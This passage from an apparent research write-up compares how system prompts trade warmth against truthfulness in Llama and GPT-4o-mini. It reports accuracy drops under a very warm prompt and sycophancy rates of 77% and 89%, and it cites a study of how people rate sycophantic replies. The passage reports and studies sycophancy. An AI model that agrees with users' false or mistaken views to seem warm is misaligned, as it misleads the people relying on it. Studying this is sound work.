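With either of the two middle prompts, both models were somewhat warmer, more accurate and more honest than with the minimal prompt. Since they improved on both goals, they can't have been on the tradeoff frontier with the minimal prompt. The instructions about accuracy probably account for much of the improvement in truthfulness, but that doesn't matter here, because the question is whether one model can be both warm and truthful.

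The gain in warmth was small, though. The extreme prompt raised empathy about four times as much in Llama and nine times as much in GPT-4o-mini, but it also made both models less accurate. Llama lost 6.6 points on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-mini lost much less than Llama on general and medical questions, dropping 0.9 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on MedQA, but the share of school mathematics problems it solved fell from 92% to 86%.

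This may overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy, because the extreme prompt included no instruction to be accurate. It may also understate the loss, because GPT-4o rated the warmth and none of the test questions combined a sad user with a false belief. Even with the accuracy-first prompt, Llama agreed with the user's opinion 77% of the time on the sycophancy test, and GPT-4o-mini did so 89% of the time.

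A very warm model may not need to agree with everything. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to personal and work conflicts, written at five levels from critical to extremely sycophantic. People rated each level as more sycophantic than the one below it, but they didn't keep rating the replies as warmer. Beyond a certain point, a model that agrees more may become less truthful without seeming any warmer.
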